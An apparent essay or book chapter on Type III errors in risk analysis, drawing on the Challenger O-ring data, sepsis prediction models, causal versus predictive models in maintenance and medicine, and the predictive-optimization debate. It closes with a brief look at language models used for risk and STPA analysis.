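The test result weights the crash rate in each condition by that condition's share of driving on the usual routes. If the company recorded a separate crash rate for each condition, it can easily correct the result by using the mountain's shares instead. Di Francesco and colleagues made a similar correction when they replaced the weld test set's share of sound welds with a site's own. But if the usual routes never have snow, the company has no crash rate for snow to use.

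### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint between segments had a primary rubber O-ring to seal it and a secondary one behind that. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring or leaked past it (blow-by). On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, held a three-hour teleconference about whether cold would make this worse. The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning was 31°F, just below freezing. On the coldest launch so far, the joints had been at 53°F.

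Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They describe a graph that was important in the discussion. It showed the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in the field joints, the ones that workers assembled at the launch site. The flight at 53°F had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest of the seven, at 75°F, had two, and the flights in between had fewer. Because the points formed a U, participants concluded that past flights provided no evidence of a temperature effect.

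That is a fair reading of those seven flights. The graph omitted the flights without damage, because people thought they contributed no information. Adding them gives a different picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The first column, with four cold flights and three warm ones, shows no obvious pattern. Adding the second column shows that every cold flight had damage and most warm ones did not. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made this comparison in its report. (It counted 20 warm flights instead of 19, apparently because it included a 1982 flight whose boosters sank before anyone could examine them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

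The graph could show how often a damaged flight had been cold, which was four times in seven. The launch decision depended on how often a cold flight had damage, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{cold}) = \frac{P(\text{cold} \mid \text{damage})\,P(\text{damage})}{P(\text{cold})} = \frac{\tfrac{4}{7} \times \tfrac{7}{23}}{\tfrac{4}{23}} = 1.$$

Nobody can work out the other two probabilities without counting the undamaged flights.

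NASA launched *Challenger* on schedule. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

The wrong cases could have led to the right decision by luck. Cherry speculates about what people would have concluded if the 75°F flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two. The right-hand arm of the U would have disappeared, leaving the coldest flight as the worst. They might then have postponed the launch because of a graph that was just as incomplete.

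### From 53°F to 31°F

Even the complete record contained no flight near freezing. Estimating the risk at 31°F required assuming how risk changes with temperature and extending that trend 22 degrees beyond the data.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published after the accident, shows how to do this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event depends on something measurable. Let $t$ be the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and $p$ the probability that the primary O-ring in one field joint erodes. At the pressure that technicians were using by then to test the joints for leaks, the fitted equation is

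$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 8.3 - 0.17\,t.$$

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of erosion by about 19%. The probability of erosion in each joint is about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. With six field joints, the expected number with erosion is two at 53°F, which matches the coldest flight, and nearly six at 31°F.

Erosion alone would not destroy the shuttle. In the scenario that the appendix considers, gas also has to leak past the eroded O-ring, erode the secondary one, and get through it. On earlier flights, 7 of 24 eroded primary O-rings had also let gas past, and in 2 of those 7 cases the gas had eroded the secondary O-ring. No secondary O-ring had ever failed, so the last step is an unknown probability, $\lambda$. The chance that at least one of the six joints fails is then

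$$1 - \left(1 - 0.95 \times \tfrac{7}{24} \times \tfrac{2}{7} \times \lambda\right)^6.$$

This comes to about 11% if $\lambda$ is one in four and about 21% if it is one in two. Six months before the launch, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had written that if the primary seal failed, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", which suggests a $\lambda$ of around one in two. The National Academies call their calculation only an illustration of a process.

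Dalal and his colleagues also used logistic regression, and estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to around 2%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the delay would have reduced the expected deaths among the crew of seven by about 0.8. The statisticians thought the most important question that night was how likely a catastrophe was if NASA launched at 31°F, which these estimates answer. Knowing whether temperature affects O-rings is only a step towards that answer.

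*Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the extrapolation "enormous" and argues that logistic regression is inherently unsuitable for forecasting outside the range of the data. It proposes a model that uses experts' judgment about the physics where there are no data. The criticism is reasonable, because the 90% interval for erosion at 31°F runs from about 50% to nearly 100%, even assuming that the curve has the right shape.

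But this dispute is about the accuracy of an answer to the right question. A bad extrapolation to 31°F would still be an estimate of what happens at 31°F. The uncertainty also matters less for the decision than one might expect, because even the low end of the interval is many times the erosion rate on a warm day.

### What the engineers knew

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, later blamed Thiokol's engineers for the disaster because they had not drawn the complete graph. In a 2002 reply, Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other co-authors disputed both that the engineers had asked the wrong question and that the engineers had the data to draw Tufte's graph.

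According to Boisjoly and his co-authors, the engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two earlier flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the others in September 1985, along with much other information, but received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough. On the 53°F flight, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the joints were still cold from the preceding days.

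The engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, a sign that an O-ring had failed to seal, and Tufte's graph combined it with other damage. At 75°F, blow-by had left light grey soot along 30 to 40 degrees of a joint's circumference. At 53°F, it had left black soot along 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another. In a laboratory experiment, the engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. The O-ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

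The engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. They had asked whether the seals had ever worked in such conditions, and the answer was no. Thiokol's management at first agreed and put the recommendation in writing. The commission confirms that the managers reversed it after NASA asked them to reconsider, although the engineers still objected.

The reply doesn't settle everything. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and he and his co-authors admit that two flights are not normally strong grounds for a general conclusion. Their account is also hard to reconcile with that of Dalal and his colleagues, since nobody could plot seven flights against temperature knowing the temperature of only two. The commission says that "the managers" compared the damaged flights, which would resolve the conflict if the managers had figures that the engineers lacked.

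On this evidence, the Type III error lies more with the people who reversed the recommendation than with those who made it. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol said that the temperature data were "not conclusive" for predicting blow-by, which was probably correct for the data it had considered. But inconclusive data are a reason to wait when someone has to show that a launch is safe. Boisjoly et al. say that NASA had shifted the burden of proof so that someone had to show that the launch was dangerous, and under that standard inconclusive data are a reason to go ahead.

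### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so many American hospitals use software that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. One widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a company that sells patient-record systems.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients in Michigan and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in several such tests by outside researchers, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. (An AUC of 0.5 means a model ranks patients no better than a coin toss.) A hospital that bought the model because it scored 0.83 elsewhere may have relied on a correct answer about another hospital's patients. *Transforming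 sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the disease, mentions differences in patients, medical practice and data quality as reasons results don't transfer between hospitals. The score also depends on how researchers define sepsis.

The cases can be wrong even when a hospital tests the model on its own patients. An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. But the model works from the patient's record, which changes as soon as a worried doctor orders tests or antibiotics. A score that rises after those orders may only reflect the doctor's suspicion. Researchers in Michigan later counted only the predictions the model made before clinicians acted, and its accuracy fell to roughly chance.

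Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and the hospital counts every alert up to the moment when they meet the formal definition of the disease:

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician already suspects sepsis | 70 | 65 |
| Nobody suspects it yet | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

Suppose the model also flags 20% of patients who never develop sepsis. It flags 6 of the 30 septic patients whom nobody suspects yet, which is also 20%, so an alert doesn't help distinguish them from patients without sepsis. The model looks useful overall because it flags 71% of all patients with sepsis, but that figure is irrelevant if the hospital bought the model to find the unsuspected cases.

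Researchers also have to decide whether a case is a patient or a single prediction. A patient-level evaluation might take each patient's highest score over the whole stay and check whether patients with sepsis had higher ones, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert has only the scores so far. The choice also affects the false alarm rate. Suppose the model calculates a score every hour, and each score for a patient without sepsis has a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm. If the scores were independent, about 45% of these patients would have at least one false alarm over a five-day stay of 120 hours. Consecutive scores resemble each other, so the actual share would be lower, but it could still be much higher than the 0.5% rate per prediction.

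Epic has since released a second version, which hundreds of American hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This range is better than the first version's, although the tests may not be directly comparable. But the study also found large differences between institutions, many alerts, and a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). It advises hospitals to test the model locally.

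A model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alerts because most patients don't have sepsis. If a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, about 30% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where one patient in 20 has the disease. In a hospital where one patient in 100 has it, about 7% of the alerts are correct, so staff would have far more reason to ignore the model. An AUC of 0.92 also doesn't measure how many alerts arrive before doctors have recognized the sepsis themselves.

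### Saying what the data must cover

Engineers can prevent this kind of mismatch by writing down the conditions under which a system should work. They call these conditions its operational design domain, a term most common in automated driving. For the trucks, the domain might be dry or wet main roads in daylight at up to 55 mph. Testers would then know which conditions to include, and customers would know which limits to respect. If the company had adopted this domain, it would have had to extend it before sending the trucks onto a snowy mountain.

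The shuttle's boosters had a similar limit. NASA had certified them only down to 40°F, and *Challenger* launched in colder weather. A written limit doesn't help much if the people in charge can disregard it, as they did the night before the launch.

Test conditions don't have to match operating conditions exactly. Thiokol had fired boosters on the ground with the O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. The commission criticised the test programme because it fired the boosters on their sides and did not require them to be set up as for a flight. Boisjoly and his co-authors argue that firing a booster on its side strains the joints more than a launch does, and for longer. If they are right, the successful tests were good evidence about easier conditions, such as a flight at the same temperature, but not about a flight at 31°F.

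An operational design domain doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so "dry, wet or snowy roads" describes both the trucks' usual routes and the mountain. For this reason the National Academies want developers to specify what data they need before collecting any. They point out that most machine-learning work starts from existing data, even though the training data are in effect the specification of a learned component. They recommend analysing the intended operating conditions to find everything that might vary, examining how the data actually vary, and repeating both steps as gaps appear.

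If NASA and Thiokol had started this way, they would probably have listed joint temperature, at least after the record cold that preceded the 53°F flight. A table of flights by temperature would have had an empty row at 31°F, which people could have noticed months before the teleconference. For a sepsis model, the list should include whether a clinician already suspects the disease.

The National Academies also propose public test sets that developers could use for safety-critical systems. Each would divide the task into scenarios and state how much harm could result in each one. Developers would then try to keep the risk below an acceptable limit for a whole range of possible mixes. In the notation of the truck example, where $r_j$ would now measure expected harm, this means

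$$\max_{w \in W} \sum_j w_j r_j \le \text{limit},$$

where $W$ contains every mix of conditions that the trucks might plausibly encounter. The company would not have to know the mountain's exact weather, as long as $W$ included something at least as bad. The drawback is that a model trained to cope with every mix may be extremely cautious and perform poorly in ordinary conditions. The National Academies therefore suggest looking for methods that adapt as conditions change, for example by switching between models.

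Much of this is still a plan for research. The National Academies identify a gap in tools for specifying data requirements and acknowledge that new situations are hard to anticipate. A simulator can generate snow for a company that has none on its routes, but someone still has to check that the trucks handle simulated and real snow the same way.

### Overfitting is a different mistake

*Safety through Machine Learning Applications* (Jacobs, 2018), a master's thesis from Delft, includes Type III errors among the safety challenges of machine learning, alongside Type I and Type II errors. Overfitting does not seem to be a Type III error, because a model that overfits has learned accidental details of its training data and therefore does worse on new cases, even those of the same kind.

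An overfitted model is arguably a correct answer to the wrong question. Training is meant to find the formula that best fits a particular set of records, and an overfitted model may be exactly that formula. But the user wants predictions about cases that are not in the records.

Suppose a model for finding cracks in welds gets 1% of its training images wrong, 10% of new images from the same plant, and 30% of images from a second plant. If $\hat{E}$ is the training error, $E_P$ the error rate at the first plant and $E_Q$ the error rate at the second, then

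$$E_Q - \hat{E} = \underbrace{(E_Q - E_P)}_{20\text{ points}} + \underbrace{(E_P - \hat{E})}_{9\text{ points}}.$$

The nine points are overfitting. They shrink as the developer collects more training images from the first plant, because a large enough sample leaves few accidental details to learn. Overfitting belongs with estimation in the earlier division of losses. It is a wrong answer to the intended question, because the model was meant to recognise cracks at the first plant and did so badly. A developer who reports the 1% as the model's performance on new welds has also given a wrong answer, which a test on unseen images will expose.

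More images from the first plant may not reduce the extra 20 percentage points of error at the second. Those come from distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to develop a model and the cases it is later used on. Whether anyone makes a Type III error depends on how people respond to the shift. If the manager of the second plant tests the model on her own welds, finds that it gets 30% wrong and rejects it, the model has failed to generalise but she has asked the right question. If she adopts it because it gets only 10% wrong at the first plant, she makes a Type III error, because that figure is a correct answer about the first plant's welds rather than her own.

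The National Academies describe a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but that human champions easily outperformed after a small change to the track. The race correctly showed which pilot was faster on the original course. The controller's poor performance on the new one was an ordinary failure to generalise. A rescue service would be making a Type III error if it chose the controller for flying through unfamiliar buildings on the basis of the race result.

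The same error can lead people to reject a good model. Suppose the second plant has only thick steel welds, on which the model is accurate, but its manager tests it on a public dataset full of thin ones. The model fails the test, so she keeps paying for manual inspection, and nobody investigates her decision because it causes no accident.

The distinction is less clear when conditions change after a sound test. The first plant might replace its X-ray machine a year later, and the model might then start missing cracks. The original test answered the right question for the old machine. If the replacement was already in the budget when the model was tested, the test should have included images from the new machine. If the old machine broke without warning, the fault lies with whoever kept using the model without retesting it.

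## A prediction where the decision needs the effect of acting

A model can count the right harm in the right cases and still mislead, if it predicts what will happen when the decision depends on what acting would change. Suppose a plant has 100 acid pumps and 100 water pumps. Acid wears out seals quickly, so technicians service the acid pumps every month and the water pumps once a year. These figures are invented:

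| | Yearly failure rate if serviced monthly | Yearly failure rate if serviced yearly | Current schedule | Failures last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid pumps (100) | 2% | 30% | Monthly | 2 |
| Water pumps (100) | 4% | 6% | Yearly | 6 |

The plant trains a model on its failure records to find the riskiest pumps. The model correctly predicts a failure rate of 2% for acid pumps and 6% for water pumps. The managers want to spend their servicing budget on the risky pumps, so they swap the two schedules. The next year, 30 acid pumps and 4 water pumps fail, 34 in total instead of 8.

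The predictions were correct for a plant that went on servicing its pumps as before. To choose a schedule, the managers needed to know how many failures monthly servicing prevents, which is 28 a year among the acid pumps and 2 among the water pumps. They made a Type III error by using the predicted failure rates instead.

### What happens and what acting changes

Let $Y$ be 1 if a pump fails during the year and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome if technicians service the pump monthly, and $Y_0$ the outcome if they service it yearly. Nobody can see both for the same pump in the same year. For pumps of kind $x$, the effect of monthly servicing is the share of failures it prevents:

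$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid x].$$

A model trained on past failures estimates something else. If technicians serviced a share $\pi(x)$ of these pumps monthly, and did not pick them for reasons that also affect failure, the model approaches

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \pi(x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid x] + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x].$$

The model learned the acid pumps' failure rate with monthly servicing, because $\pi$ was 1 for them, and the water pumps' failure rate without it, because $\pi$ was 0. The managers compared the two rates as if both described pumps under the same servicing.

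Giving the model the servicing schedule as an input would not have helped. Every acid pump was serviced monthly, so the records don't show what happens to one that isn't, just as Lu's country A had no safe workplaces to learn from. Records in which the schedule varies can mislead in the opposite direction. If technicians give extra servicing to pumps that already sound rough, those pumps will probably still fail more often than the others, which will make servicing look harmful.

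Di Francesco and colleagues mention predictive maintenance among the uses of complex models that need this kind of scrutiny. They also think decision analysis requires causal reasoning that such models may be unable to do.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical example was never used on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

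Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them assigned patients with asthma a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the intensive care that lowered their risk.

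The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. They worried, for example, that pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the coefficient responsible for it.

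Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project, about 11% of whom had died. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843) and reproduced the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these patterns, and they suspect the same cause. The predicted risk also jumped at about age 86. One explanation they offer is that doctors treat the very old differently, although the jump may be an accident of the data.

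The intensive-care explanation is a judgment, which nobody tested by withholding intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, the doctors say the explanation is probably right, and add that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

Correcting the model is also hard. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing it treats asthma as harmless, which is still wrong if asthma makes staying at home much more dangerous. If the term is redrawn, the experts have to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, because the records can't show this. The experts questioned the rule only because it was absurd. If intensive care had made a very dangerous condition look slightly dangerous instead of protective,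 they might have accepted the rule.

### Harm that improves the score

If a hospital had used the pneumonia model, it might have noticed asthmatic patients dying at home despite their low predicted risk. In other cases, the harm a model causes makes the model look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens.

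Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people, and it decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so these are invented:

| | Patients | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
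|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 500 | 40% | 20% |

The model predicts 80% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones, which is correct while everyone gets radiotherapy. The centre then stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, which excludes everyone with a fast-growing tumour. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help. The number of survivors falls from 600 to 500.

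Suppose the centre then checks the model's AUC. When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of two shares: the survivors who had the higher prediction, and the patients who died who had the lower one. Before the change it was

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{400}{600} + \tfrac{300}{400}\right) \approx 0.71,$$

and afterwards it is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{400}{500} + \tfrac{400}{500}\right) = 0.80.$$

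The AUC went up because 100 more of the patients predicted to do poorly died. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was working even better than expected.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this under three main conditions. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold that separates two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. If a high prediction means a good outcome, and the treatment doesn't hurt either group, the AUC can't fall after deployment. The paper calls such a model self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the new policy takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting from it.

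This happens because only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. The gap can widen because the group with the better outlook improves or because the other group gets worse. This is true however accurate the model was beforehand, so even an excellent validation study does not rule out harm.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the centre had originally treated nobody and used the model to start treating the patients with fast tumours. Survivors would rise from 500 to 600, but the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. A centre that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, and survivors would fall back to 500.

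Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might be relevant to the poor results of the first Epic sepsis model. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of those 80. The records will contain 60 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 40. Its detection rate will appear to be 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients who benefited will count as false alarms. But a model that doesn't work in a new hospital also has a low AUC, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the AUC alone.

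A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% now do. But a common recommendation is to update a model whose performance drifts. A retrained model would predict 20% survival for these patients, the centre would go on harming them by withholding radiotherapy, and every later check would show an AUC of 0.80 and perfect calibration.

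Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change the outcome it predicts. Either patients got the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment did not affect that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, which goes slightly too far. If the centre had stopped treating the patients with *slow* tumours, survival would have stayed at 80% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated. But the change would have achieved its purpose, because 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for their survival.

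These results are theoretical, and the paper uses no patient data. Its simulations suggest that the problem can occur without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 while patients are worse off. But doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and most models use more than one yes-or-no feature. The paper leaves those cases to later work. It does name a real practice with the same structure, the use of prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That practice might be harmless or even good, depending on whether the treatment would have helped those patients.

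A self-fulfilling prediction also stops people from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold. ECMO might later improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer offers it to them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can fulfil itself even when it doesn't change the outcome. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw care might have died anyway, and the record looks the same whether or not continued care would have saved them.

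### Does any decision need only a prediction?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing the effect of a decision undermines "predictive optimization", their term for machine learning that makes decisions about people by predicting their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for setting bail, screening families for child abuse and approving loans. They list seven flaws, including poor proxies and unrepresentative data, and report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases.

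Their first flaw is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. One student may be likely to drop out because she is struggling, and another because he is moving away. A tutor can help only the first, but a model might give both the same score. Decisions can also change the outcome the model predicted. Setting a higher bail because of a high predicted risk can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and charging a risky borrower more interest can make repayment less likely. Wang and colleagues add that a prediction narrows the options people consider. If a model predicts who will miss a court date, a judge may jail those people when it might be better to help them attend.

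"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show why theirs is not harmful. The abstract of the version published in 2024 says instead that the concerns about predictive optimization cause it to "fail on its own terms".

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) made the opposing case earlier, in *Prediction Policy Problems*. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions resemble the umbrella decision. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. A patient who will soon die of something else goes through the operation and a slow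 recovery for little benefit, so predicting which patients will die soon can show whom not to operate on.

Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this. They say they have found none in which someone could identify the best intervention without a causal model.

Safety work does include cases like the umbrella one. An operator deciding whether to evacuate an offshore platform before a storm needs a good forecast, since flying the crew home doesn't change the storm. The operator also needs to know the effect of evacuating, but everyone already knows that people will be safer on shore. A prediction is therefore enough when people can combine it with what they already know to work out how each available action would turn out.

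One simple version of this condition applies when acting multiplies everyone's risk by the same known factor $k$. Then

$$\tau(x) = (1-k)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x],$$

so the people at highest risk without the action are also those it helps most. If a pill cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, $k$ is 0.75. The pill prevents 5 heart attacks among 100 people with a 20% risk, and 1 among 100 people with a 4% risk. A doctor with a limited supply can rank patients by predicted risk alone.

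The condition fails when $k$ differs between cases. In the pump example, monthly servicing multiplies the failure rate by 1/15 for acid pumps and by 2/3 for water pumps. Radiotherapy multiplies the death rate by 3/4 for fast tumours and by 1 for slow ones. A tutor's $k$ is also about 1 for the student who is moving away. The model must also predict $Y_0$, the outcome *without* the action. The pump and pneumonia models failed this requirement too, because the records already included the benefit of servicing or intensive care.

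Much of the dispute between the two sides is about which options and consequences belong in the decision, as bail shows. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so $k$ is 0 and the predicted risk of missing court is exactly the risk that jail would prevent. If the judge's only options are jail and release, and missed court dates are all that matters, this is an umbrella problem. It stops being one if the judge could also send reminders, which might work well for forgetful defendants and badly for those who intend to flee, or if time in jail affects whether people commit crimes after they leave.

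Even the narrow version is difficult, because courts record whether a defendant turned up only if the judge released him. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime of every kind while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They warn that such gains depend on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions, and on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under a different decision.

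Wang and colleagues' presumption seems right where $k$ is unknown and likely to vary, as with students at risk of dropping out. It seems too strong as a general rule, because people who decide without a model are also predicting, often badly, and they don't know $k$ either. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would each produce large social benefits and pay for themselves. They call for more development and careful evaluation before any of them is expanded.

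The two sides may be moving closer together. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper by more than 30 researchers, including all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. It starts from the observation that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems.

### What it costs to learn the effect

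A randomised trial is the most direct way to answer the causal question. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which doctors or nurses have access to the model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. The biology trial used much the same design to study novices' access to language models. Such a trial measures the overall effect of using the model, including the effect of how people respond to it.

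Caruana and colleagues object that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. That is true of withholding intensive care from asthmatics. Randomising access to a model is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the model helps, because a hospital that simply installs it is also experimenting on its patients, but without a comparison group.

The main cost is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

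$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each half. The fall in survival at the cancer centre, from 60% to 50%, would take about 385. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises doctors needs more. With 20 patients per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number roughly doubles to 750. If the model is harmful, about 75 additional patients in the model's half will die unless the investigators stop early. That is a terrible price, but a health system that adopted the model for 10,000 such patients a year without a trial would lose 1,000 of them annually.

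Trials of this kind are impractical for rare accidents. Showing that a model halves a refinery's one-in-200 yearly chance of an explosion would take about 9,400 refinery-years in each group of the trial, so an oil company would have to measure a proxy such as leaks instead. Wang and colleagues note that a lender would have to wait years to find out whether borrowers defaulted. They also note that evidence about effects is often specific to one place, which makes it harder to sell the same model everywhere.

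A staged roll-out costs less and limits the damage. Suppose the plant had picked ten acid pumps at random and moved only those to yearly servicing. The expected number of failures among them in a year would have risen from 0.2 to three. At the failure rates in the table, the chance of at least two failures would have been about 85%, compared with under 2% if the schedule made no difference. The plant would probably have learned of its mistake after about three additional failures instead of 28. It could have limited the damage further by choosing pumps that had a spare beside them.

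Giving wards the model in random order lets the hospital compare those that have it with those still waiting. If every ward received it on the same day, the hospital could compare outcomes only before and after, and other policies or general trends may have changed them in the meantime. The later wards have to wait even if the model turns out to be good, and the hospital has to track patient outcomes throughout the rollout. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI seemed to centre on predictive performance, and monitoring that would have missed the deaths at the cancer centre.

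The third option is to estimate the effect from existing records, using a causal model that predicts the outcome under each action. This exposes nobody to a new policy, but the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors sent patients to intensive care partly because the patients looked frightened, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong by an unknown amount. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the error, because they measure how well a model predicts outcomes under the old policy.

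The records must also contain examples of each action for each kind of case. The acid pump records didn't, so no statistical method could have recovered the 30% failure rate from them. An engineer could have estimated it from what is known about how acid attacks seals, or run a few pumps to failure on a test rig, though doctors can't do the equivalent with asthmatic patients. The rig would need the same acid, temperature and pressure as the plant, and the test would take several months.

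## Language models asked to do the risk analysis

Suppose the managers with the 200 pumps gave a language model their failure records and asked, "Which pumps are most likely to fail next year?" The correct answer is the water pumps. A human consultant might have walked past the acid pumps and asked why technicians were servicing them every month. Kimball thought asking such questions was the consultant's job. A language model can ask them too, but it usually has only what the user typed or attached, and its training often rewards it for answering.

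Developers improve models at mathematics and coding by giving them problems with known solutions and rewarding correct answers. Suppose a correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer or "I can't tell" gets none. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering gets $p$ points on average, so the model scores highest by always answering. If developers instead give $c$ points for declining, then declining is the better choice whenever $p < c$. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for declining that ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

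Such a reward may help with unanswerable questions, but a misframed question has an answer. If the model is 99% sure which pumps will fail most often, answering earns 0.99 and declining earns at most 0.8. To reward the model for noticing that the managers need to know the effect of servicing, the developer would have to know what decision the question was meant to inform, and exam problems don't include that information.

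### Where the wrong question gets in

The managers misframed the pump question in the prompt, but a user can also misframe a problem in the description of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands between the parts of a system, even when no part has broken. A language model reads the description and lists the people and devices that give commands. For each command, the software creates four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

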